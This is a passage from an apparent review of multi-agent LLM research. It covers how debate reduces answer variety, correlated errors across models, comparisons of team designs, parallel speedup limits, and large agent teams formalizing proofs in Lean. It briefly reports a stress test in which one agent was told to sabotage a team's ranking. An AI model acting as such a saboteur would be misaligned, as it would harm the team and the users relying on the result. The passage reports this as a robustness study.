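On the two multiple-choice tests, β was close to zero in every condition. On GSM-Hard, β was about 0.25 when agents revised alone, seeing only their own answers, so variety kept growing with team size. In debate, β was about zero and variety levelled off near 1.8. Agents given a placebo, unrelated text of the same length and style, kept as much variety as agents revising alone. The loss of variety on GSM-Hard was therefore caused by reading relevant answers, rather than by reading more text or having another attempt.

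Debate and solitary revision differed by less than two points of accuracy on all three tests. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 26.4% and solitary revision 28.2%, compared with 10.0% for a single agent. But the prompts told agents to answer before giving their reasoning. Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning written after the answer hardly helped, so the format probably explains part of the single agent's low score.

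The theory behind the law also predicts that the effect of communication depends only on the product kτ, where k is the number of agents each agent reads per round and τ is the number of rounds. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the most common answer adopts it with probability α each time it reads an agent that gave that answer. After reading k such agents in each of τ rounds, it still disagrees with probability (1 − α)^(kτ). Reading four agents in one round should therefore have about the same effect as reading one agent in each of four rounds.

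The results on GSM-Hard fit the theory fairly well. With ten agents, the share of pairs that agreed rose from about 0.5 when the product was 2 to between 0.66 and 0.69 when it was 12, and set-ups with the same product never differed by more than 0.06. The MMLU results are a much weaker test, because agreement ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 when the product was 4, a wider spread than the typical difference in agreement between one product and another. The theory also assumes that agents with the most common answer keep it, but on GSM-Hard only 54% to 63% of them still had it after two rounds of debate.

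Fitting c and β to results from teams of two, three and five agents lets the law predict the effective size of larger teams. For GSM-Hard debates with 30 agents, the predicted effective size was 1.72 and the measured size was 1.79. Over teams of 7 to 30 agents, the average prediction error was 5.5% for Qwen, 5.8% for Ministral and 11.9% for Llama, but 27% for teams that mixed all three. For teams of copies of one model, assuming a constant correlation was only slightly worse, with errors of 6.6% to 14.1%. The extra parameter β mainly helps where variety keeps growing.

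Bertalanič and Fortuna report that their curve fits all 44 combinations of model, test and condition with an R² of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, they fit the ratio N_eff / N, which falls steeply as agents are added whenever the effective size hardly grows. A curve can match that fall closely and still substantially misestimate the effective size of a large team.

### Why variety doesn't predict accuracy

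Agents can agree because they share a mistake or because they are all right. If 27 of 30 agents give the right answer and three give the same wrong one, the team's effective size by the entropy measure is only 1.38 agents, even though the vote is correct by a wide margin. A team this accurate would show little variety in its answers even if its 30 agents were independent.

Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored 87.2% alone on the hard MMLU questions, and five copies of it had an effective size of 1.02 agents after a debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that stronger reasoning amplifies conformity. Some of the agreement must arise because the model is right more often, but the debate also raised agreement above its initial level.

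GSM-Hard shows the opposite problem, in which more varied answers add little accuracy. Agents that revised alone had more than three times as much variety in their answers as debating agents but scored only 1.8 points higher. A word problem has many possible wrong answers, so agents can disagree and still all be wrong. Measured by correctness, the team that revised alone counted as 1.43 agents and the debating team as 1.10.

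Even the correctness measure isn't enough to predict a vote's accuracy. A common approximation treats the share of right votes as a bell curve and uses N_eff to set its width. In the two-part test, with p̄ = 0.6 and N_eff = 6, this predicts that a very large team will be right about 69% of the time. The bell curve has the correct average and variance but the wrong shape. The true figure is 50%, because the team is always right on the easier half and always wrong on the harder half.

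Bertalanič and Fortuna forecast the accuracy of debates among copies of the same model to within two points. This was not very hard, because when the effective size is near 1, the forecast is close to a single agent's accuracy. Their forecasts for mixed teams were off by up to 7.2 points.

### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues use information theory to explain why teams of identical agents stop improving. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z₁, …, Z_n the responses. Their first result is

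I(Z₁, …, Z_n; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X),

which means that the responses can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the question leaves. This is always true but, like Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents, it ignores what a real model can gain by computing more on the same information.

A second bound adds up the information that each response carries by itself, assuming that responses are independent once the question and the correct answer are known. This sum is largest when every call goes to the most informative model, so the bound gives no reason to prefer a mixed team.

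The case for mixing rests on a third result about *effective channels*, which are sources of evidence that don't repeat one another. The result assumes that independent pieces of evidence together determine the answer, and that each channel reveals each piece with probability α, independently of the other channels. After K channels, the expected share of uncertainty remaining is at most (1 − α)^K. If α = 0.3, this bound is 70% for one channel, 49% for two and about 17% for five.

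This produces the familiar curve that rises quickly and then flattens. But the theorem assumes that the channels are independent, so it can't show that a second model provides a new one. That depends on whether the two models detect different things.

The number of channels is unknown in practice, so Yang and colleagues estimate it with a quantity called K*. An embedding model turns each full response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program calculates the similarity of every pair of vectors, puts the results in a matrix and scales it so that its eigenvalues λⱼ add up to 1. Then

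K* = 2^(−Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ).

K* is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and n if they are all at right angles to each other. With two responses whose similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and K* is 1.38. Calculating K* doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The table shows voting results on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the personas were prompts such as "You are a careful logician".

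| | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different personas and models | 1.52 | 87.5% |

K* measures how much the responses differ as text, not how much evidence they contain. Giving agents personas raised K* about three times as much as using different models did, but hardly changed accuracy. Across all the tests, the correlation between K* and accuracy was about 0.39, so K* explains only about 15% of the variation in accuracy. Variety among the correct responses predicted accuracy better, but calculating it requires the answer key, and it also tends to rise when more responses are correct.

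### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang and colleagues found that two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones. On average over the tests, two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7% by voting and 67.9% by debate, while 16 identical agents scored 65.3% and 65.5%.

The baseline is the average of three teams, one for each model, so it includes teams built from the weaker models, whereas a designer would choose the best of the three. The two diverse agents also can't represent all three models, so the pair may have left out the weakest.

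The proposed explanation for the two-agent vote's advantage, diversity, can't be right if ties are broken at random. The vote is then right whenever both agents are right and half of the time when only one is, so its accuracy is exactly the average of the two agents' accuracies, whether or not they make the same mistakes. Unless the tie-break uses some other information, the advantage must come from which models took part, how the personas changed their answers, or how the program scored them.

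Yang and colleagues report each model's formal logic results with and without personas. Each question is worth 0.8 points. The first column averages the three models, as their main baseline does.

| Voting agents | Identical agents, average | Best single model with personas | Mixed models with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.7% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 39.2% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
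| 12 | 42.3% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 43.1% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The mixed team scores far above the averaged baseline, but its results range from two questions below to five questions above those of the best single model with personas. Most of its apparent advantage on this test therefore comes from the personas and the choice of baseline. In debates with four or more agents, the mixed team beat the best single model by 5 to 14 points, although those debates generally scored lower than votes.

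Some of the persona effect may come from how the answers were scored. Two copies of gpt-5-mini that voted on answers scored 0% without personas and 35.7% with them. Guessing would score about 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to recognize the answers given without personas. The personas may have changed the format of the answers.

Ferreira and colleagues found that personas had the opposite effect in debates among 23 small models. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with using none. More varied personas reduced accuracy less but didn't outperform the plain prompt. These personas were deliberately strange, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so more sensible ones might do better. Giving the agents different temperatures made no noticeable difference.

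### Different vendors, same mistakes

Mixing models from different companies helps less if they fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Two related versions of Llama agreed on 97% of such questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, each missed about 22% of all the questions and agreed on 99.87% of those they both missed. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which reduces the benefit of combining the best ones.

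*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines how 37 models answered more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. All 37 failed on 160 of them. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular option would have received about 23% of the answers. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of them did. Some of these questions may have errors in the answer key, but where the key is right, no vote or selector could recover the correct answer from these models' responses.

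The problem also affects panels of models that judge other models' work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study titled *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The formula for N_eff gives nine judges two effective votes when their correlation is about 0.44.

Agents built on different companies' models can still answer less alike than copies of one model. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams of Qwen, Llama and Ministral, pairs with the same model agreed 82% of the time after debate, and pairs with different models agreed 76% of the time. At 30 agents, mixing models raised the variety of answers from 1.12 to 1.34 on the hard MMLU questions and from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard. But the mixed team was less accurate on the MMLU questions, at 44.5% compared with 57.9% for copies of Qwen. The size of that gap is uncertain because the two teams answered different selections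 of questions, but the result shows that more variety doesn't guarantee a better team.

If a designer mixes models, one agent of each gives most of the benefit. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.9 between copies of the same model and 0.5 between different models. Three agents, one from each of three models, count as 1.5 independent agents. Ten copies of each model, 30 agents in total, count as only 1.57.

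### When a mixed team should win

A simple example shows what mixing requires. Three models answer two-option questions and then vote.

| Accuracy of the three models | Mistakes | Vote | Best model alone | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | identical | 70.0% | 70% | 70.0% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | independent | 78.4% | 70% | 97.3% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | independent | 79.2% | 90% | 98.4% |

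A mixed team should beat its best member by voting when the members have comparable skill and make different mistakes. If one member is much better, the others can outvote it when it is right. The team then needs a method for identifying which member is right on each question, and the last column shows how much a perfect method would add.

Ferreira and colleagues found gains when small models of weak or middling ability voted together. In 19 combinations of team and knowledge test, debate beat the team's best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, the gain over the best member averaged 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for a vote among the same models. But the teams made nine calls and the best member made one, so part of the gain comes from repeated sampling.

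Unequal skill is a common problem for Mixture-of-Agents, in which a final model combines the proposals of several others. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Self-MoA, which instead takes all the proposals from the best model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen1.5-110B won 65.7% of comparisons when it combined six proposals from WizardLM, and 59.1% when it combined one from each of six models. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, since Wang and colleagues had measured 61.3% for the same kind of mixture.

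Li and colleagues also built teams from three small models with different strengths: a general model best on MMLU, a programming model best on CRUX (a test of predicting what code does) and a mathematics model best on MATH. The general model combined the proposals in every team.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to the best model for each test | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% | 61.7% |
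| Six proposals from the best model for each test | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% | 62.7% |
| Two proposals from each model | 67.9% | 42.9% | 64.4% | 58.4% |
| Mixture with the best average | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |

Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of models, and on average one call to the right specialist beat all of them. But this requires knowing which model suits the question. Sending all six calls to the programming model, which had the best overall average, doesn't require that knowledge and scored 59.7%. The best mixture scored 0.35 points higher, a lead too small to matter, especially because it was the best of 13.

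Across more than 70 sets of proposals, the team's accuracy rose with both the quality and variety of the proposals, but quality had the larger effect on all three tests. Adding a model of equal skill can therefore help. Li and colleagues combined 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate, raised accuracy by about two points, while adding a weaker model lowered it by more than 1.5. But in a smaller test, a mixture of proposals from Qwen and Llama scored 70.7%, between the scores for six proposals from Qwen (69.0%) and six from Llama (71.3%). Qwen combined the proposals each time, so even the team with six Llama proposals used two models.

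In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team can recognize and follow the member who is right. Each test had 100 questions, and four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to identify the agent with the most expertise on the question and named that agent in the prompt.

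| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83.0% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% | 61.0% |
| Discussion | 86.0% | 76.0% | 51.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Discussion, expert named | 86.0% | 83.0% | 60.0% | 36.0% | 75.0% |
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 73.5% |
| At least one model right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79.0% |

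Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those are relative gaps to the last row, where the "best member" can be a different model for every question. The teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four tests, differences too small to distinguish from chance, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Still, a user who knew which model was best could have used it alone and skipped the discussion.

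Discussion was more accurate than voting on all five tests, by 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam. It took several times as many model calls, but using those extra calls for more votes wouldn't necessarily have helped on questions that most members usually got wrong.

The paper concludes that teams fail mainly because they don't follow an expert, not because they can't identify one. Its benchmark results are mixed on this. Identification was the larger problem on three of the five tests. Naming the expert added 7 points on GPQA and left another 5.8 to gain. It added 9 and left 2.3 on SimpleQA, and added 12 and left 4 on MATH-500.

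The conclusion fits the paper's ranking tasks better. In one, agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent has the expert solution. Telling the team which agent was the expert didn't reduce the team's error. In one transcript, the expert explains why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another agent then suggests moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Agents can compromise this way on a ranking but not on a multiple-choice question. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and teams fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to eight agents. These experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may behave differently.

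A team that tends not to defer to any one member may also be harder to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, the team's error hardly increased.

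## Tasks that can be divided among agents

Shared mistakes limit a team whose members all answer the same question, but these mistakes matter less when the agents do different work, because each agent covers something the others don't. Suppose the answer to a question is in one of 500 documents, and each agent has time to read 100. One agent has a 20% chance of reading the right document. If five agents each pick 100 at random, the chance that at least one of them reads it is 67%. If they divide the documents equally, one of them is certain to read it.

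A majority vote doesn't suit a team like this, because only one agent has read the right document and the vote would discard the only answer with evidence behind it. A lead agent or a program has to assemble the results instead, as in the planner-worker arrangement. A vote can also be right when some of the agents are wrong, but a job with five parts fails if any part is wrong. If each part is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job is right only 77% of the time. This is true whether one agent does all five parts or five agents do one each, so dividing a job doesn't by itself make the result more reliable. It can save time and keep each agent's context short, which helped the fresh agents in Anchan and Sen's ledger task.

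In Anthropic's research system, described in 2025, a lead agent plans the research and starts other agents, which look for different parts of the answer at the same time. On an internal test, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent in relative terms (for example, 76% instead of 40%). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's figure that the system uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent with the same number of tokens as the team would have been a harder baseline.

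### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tried to make that comparison fairer by giving single agents and teams the same tools, the same prompts and the same maximum number of steps in total. They compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator gives out the work and checks what comes back.
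- In a decentralized team, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also write to one another.

All six benchmarks require an agent to use tools and gather information as it works. Kim and colleagues ran eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each benchmark, for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table shows the single agents' average score on four of the benchmarks and the relative change in that score for three of the team designs.

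| | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The relative changes range from +80.8% to −70.0%, but the loss was larger than the gain in percentage points. The centralized team gained 28 points on financial analysis (from 34.9% to 63.1%), and the independent agents lost 40 points on crafting (from 56.8% to 17.0%).

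Transcripts show how the same kind of team can do so well at financial analysis and so badly at crafting. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent had anything useful to do, because looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources one at a time, and didn't cover enough of them. A team could search several kinds of source at once.

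The losses on crafting are partly due to Kim and colleagues giving a team the same total number of steps as a single agent, which left each agent in the team with fewer. That suits a search with separate branches, but an agent with few steps may not finish a long chain of actions. Adding agents that each have the full number of steps might do less harm. The −70.0% for independent agents isn't evidence against voting, since those agents never voted.

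Use also differed under equal limits. The paper measured coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, at 58% for independent agents, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid teams.

On the two programming benchmarks, most teams did slightly worse than one agent. Every design lost between 2% and 15% on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, where Sander and colleagues found a small gain from extra agents, independent agents gained 2% and centralized teams lost 19%. Each combination covered 20 tasks on these benchmarks, so one task changed the score by five percentage points.

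### The 45% threshold and other predictions

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results to predict a system's score from properties such as the single agent's accuracy, the number of tools and the overhead. Using this model, they found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. A plausible reason is that a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes to correct, while coordinating the agents takes just as much work.

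The threshold is only a rough guide. There are six benchmarks, and crafting, the one with the largest losses, has both a high single-agent score and steps that must follow in order, so it's hard to tell which caused the losses. Decentralized teams gained 5.6% on office tasks, although the single agent scored 62.9%. Chance also contributes to the apparent link between high single-agent scores and small gains. When a single agent happens to do well on a sample of 50 tasks, its score is too high and the team's apparent gain is too low by the same amount.

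The effect of the number of tools is even less certain. The fitted model associates more tools with larger losses for teams, because each agent has less room to learn and use them. But teams lost little on office tasks, which involve 16 tools, and centralized teams lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, which involves two. Kim and colleagues explain that loss by saying that two tools hardly justify coordination. If having many tools and having few are both reasons not to use a team, the number of tools can't be a good basis for deciding whether to use one.

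Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times among independent agents and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the transcripts, of how much extra work failures of coordination caused. They can't be read as ratios of failed tasks. On crafting, for example, a team couldn't fail even 4.4 times as many tasks as the single agent, which already failed 43% of them. A more direct measure divides the team's error rate by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varies widely by task. From the scores above, it is 1.9 for independent agents on crafting and 0.57 for centralized teams on financial analysis. Both measures favour checking the work before it goes into the final result, but the difference in accuracy is much smaller than 17.2 against 4.4 suggests.

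The statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores left out of the fitting. It still identified the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases, because that only requires predicting which design scores highest. If the model predicts 40% for one agent and 50% for a team, and the true scores are 60% and 75%, both predictions are badly wrong but the choice is right. The choice is also easy when one design wins on a benchmark with nearly every language model, because the results for eight language models then show which design will probably win with the ninth. Kim and colleagues say that the statistical model generalizes only "in a restricted sense". It may help someone choose a design for work much like these benchmarks, but it predicts the actual score poorly.

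### Amdahl's law

Dividing a job can save time even when it doesn't improve the result. Amdahl's law, which engineers developed for computers with several processors, limits the saving. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, s workers can finish at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. For example, suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes and 90 of those minutes can be divided. Five agents need 10 minutes for the sequential part and 18 for the rest. The total is 28 minutes, about 3.6 times as fast.

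| Share of the work that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

When only a fifth of the work can be done in parallel, the third, fourth and fifth agents together save almost no time. A team that reaches the speedup limit finishes the same work sooner, but its result is no more likely to be right.

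In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks that together made up a mathematics library, a data analysis or a drawing. The highly parallel version had 18 independent subtasks, the mixed version had ten independent subtasks and a chain of ten, and the serial version had 16 subtasks that depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance so that the agents didn't spend time dividing them. They ran every set-up five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

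Teams saved the most time on the highly parallel version, less on the mixed one and almost none on the serial one, as the law predicts. The typical speedup on the highly parallel version was 2.19 times, compared with an average limit of 2.74 for teams of two to five. If the 2.19 figure covers those sizes equally, the teams got most of the possible saving. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude's teams weren't significantly below the limit.

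Amdahl's formula doesn't quite fit this experiment. Agents can't split a subtask, so when five agents share 18 subtasks, at least one agent has to do four. If all the subtasks take equally long and the other two must run alone, the team needs the time of six subtasks instead of 20, which limits the speedup to 3.3 instead of 3.6. In the mixed version, the formula's limit is too low. One agent could work through the chain of ten subtasks while a second did the ten independent ones, which would halve the time. The formula gives a limit of 1.3 for two agents because it doesn't allow for other work during the sequential part. For work with a known plan, the longest chain of dependent steps is a better guide to how much time a team can save.

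Real teams also have to agree on who does what. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own subtasks in a second experiment, the teams had problems familiar from computer networks, such as conflicting changes to shared work, time lost to messages and delays caused by slow agents. A coordinator reduces conflicts because only one agent decides what to change, but if it hands out fixed assignments, one slow agent can delay everyone.

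### Teams that build web applications

Vals AI measured quality, time and cost in one test of GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models built 50 complete web applications from written specifications, and a separate program clicked through each application to test it. In a team, the lead agent could run up to five others at once. Vals AI ran each set-up once. The table shows the single agent's results followed by the team's.

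| | Tests passed | Cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium effort | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 minutes |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum effort | 89% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 minutes |

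Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant, a gain of 7.3 points for Sol at medium effort (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005), and it remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. The other results don't rule out a benefit. For Opus at maximum effort, the interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3, so the team may have been considerably better, but it cost almost $100 more per application.

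Sol's significant gain is an exception to the 45% threshold, because the single agent already passed 77.6% of the tests. Web applications divide easily into separate parts, and this may matter more than how well one agent does alone.

For Sol at medium effort, the team was also reasonable value. It cost $1.85 more than the single agent, or about 25 cents per extra point. Maximum effort without a team cost $3.60 more and added 11.4 points, or about 32 cents per point, and it took three times as long. But a single Opus agent at medium effort passed 91.5% of the tests for $4.08, scoring higher and costing less than Sol at maximum effort, with or without a team. A user willing to spend about $4 would have gotten a better result by switching models than by adding agents.

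Sol's lead handed out parts of the application within the first few minutes, then tested the result itself. At maximum effort, its team worked 1.4 times as fast as a single agent. By Amdahl's law, five agents would get that speedup if only about 35% of the work could run in parallel. Opus's lead usually wrote an agreement first on how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Each wave had to wait for the one before it, so the team took longer than a single agent. At maximum effort, the agents working for Opus's lead reread a median of 224 million tokens of earlier context per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

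### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Much larger teams worked on formal mathematics in 2026. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the task was to write out every step in Lean. Dozens of agents did this in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code and about six billion output tokens.

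Their first attempts failed. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the agents lost track of which results depended on which, and duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from researchers at Columbia University that keeps all the statements in a directed acyclic graph:

1. An agent splits a statement into smaller ones that would together prove it.
2. The graph records which statements depend on which.
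3. Other agents look up the unproved statements that are ready for work, and each takes one.
4. Lean checks every proof, and a proved statement becomes available to all the agents.

The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so that many agents can work without editing the same file. A researcher occasionally gave instructions about priorities.

The fourth step is essential in a job of this size. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 5%. In the treasure chest problem, a worker's wrong count of rubies passed straight into the total, whereas Lean rejects a faulty proof before another agent can build on it. Lean therefore serves as an exact selector for every part of the job, but few other kinds of work have such a checker.

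In November, a team of 1,000 agents produced another proof of the same result in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes its simpler arrangement of one lead and 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of capacity at about 100 agents. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and they worked without Prove2Me or directions from a researcher. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and used a third as many output tokens.

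The second run was about nine times as fast, but its agents also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the argument and 47 lemmas from the September proof. It's therefore unclear how much of the speedup came from having more agents. Many of the 1,000 agents also seem to have had little to do. They wrote an average of about 70,000 output tokens each per hour, compared with about 450,000 in September if 50 agents took part then. The helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for the lead to give them work or for Lean to finish checking.

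The company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to formalize an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed the agents for 24 days and obtained 43.1 million lines of Lean. Writing out every step exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many small errors. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, gave the agents a blueprint based on the existing literature, so the agents didn't have to work out how to divide the job from nothing.

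Both theorems already had proofs, so the agents could see what the parts were and roughly how they fitted together. Software can be divided in a similar way when there is a clear specification and a way to test the result. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. These projects show that large teams can finish very large jobs, but not whether a team half the size would have taken twice as long or only slightly longer.

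A clear division of work also seems to make coordination easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another like tools, making a specific request and getting a specific result. It reports more trouble among long-lived agents that have their own goals and no hierarchy. A statement for Lean to check is an example of a very specific request.

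### More speed or more ability

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly bring speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Naam is responding to forecasts in which millions of copies of a model improve AI so fast that its abilities far exceed ours. Those forecasts assume much larger gains from parallel work than experiments have found. Naam gives the example of OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Something other than the supply of AI work, perhaps the computers needed to run experiments, may have limited the research, much as the sequential part of a job limits the speedup in Amdahl's law.

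The formal proofs fit this view fairly well. Mathematicians had expected the Fermat project to take years. The agents finished it in days, but they followed a known argument. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is harder to fit to this view because, according to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. But the same model might have found the solution with fewer agents or more time, so the result doesn't show that the team's size was responsible.

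Whether a team is merely faster than one agent or can do more also depends on the deadline, as the timeouts on Terminal-Bench showed. For most purposes, one agent can't do a project that would take it ten years.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against Naam because it did vary the number of agents. Agents without fixed roles shared their discoveries in a common folder while they worked. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar problems that an agent has to explore, a team of k communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4k independent ones, even though a task counted as solved if any of the independent agents solved it. The advantage grew with k. The teams also reliably solved a task that no agent solved alone. In another test, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had to make the smallest possible program for recognizing handwritten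 digits. Working together, they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working alone and 2,461 for the best human solution.

An agent that explores a problem for hours learns things the others can use, such as which approaches fail, whereas agents that answer an exam question all start with the same information. This may be why communication helped here but did little for debates. Park and colleagues add that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Program size is a clear measure that an agent can check immediately, so research without such a measure would be a harder test.

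The ARC-AGI-3 results are also compatible with Naam's argument, because a team can perform as well as four times as many independent agents and still gain less from each additional agent. The largest teams in the experiment had 33 agents and solved about 8% of the tasks.
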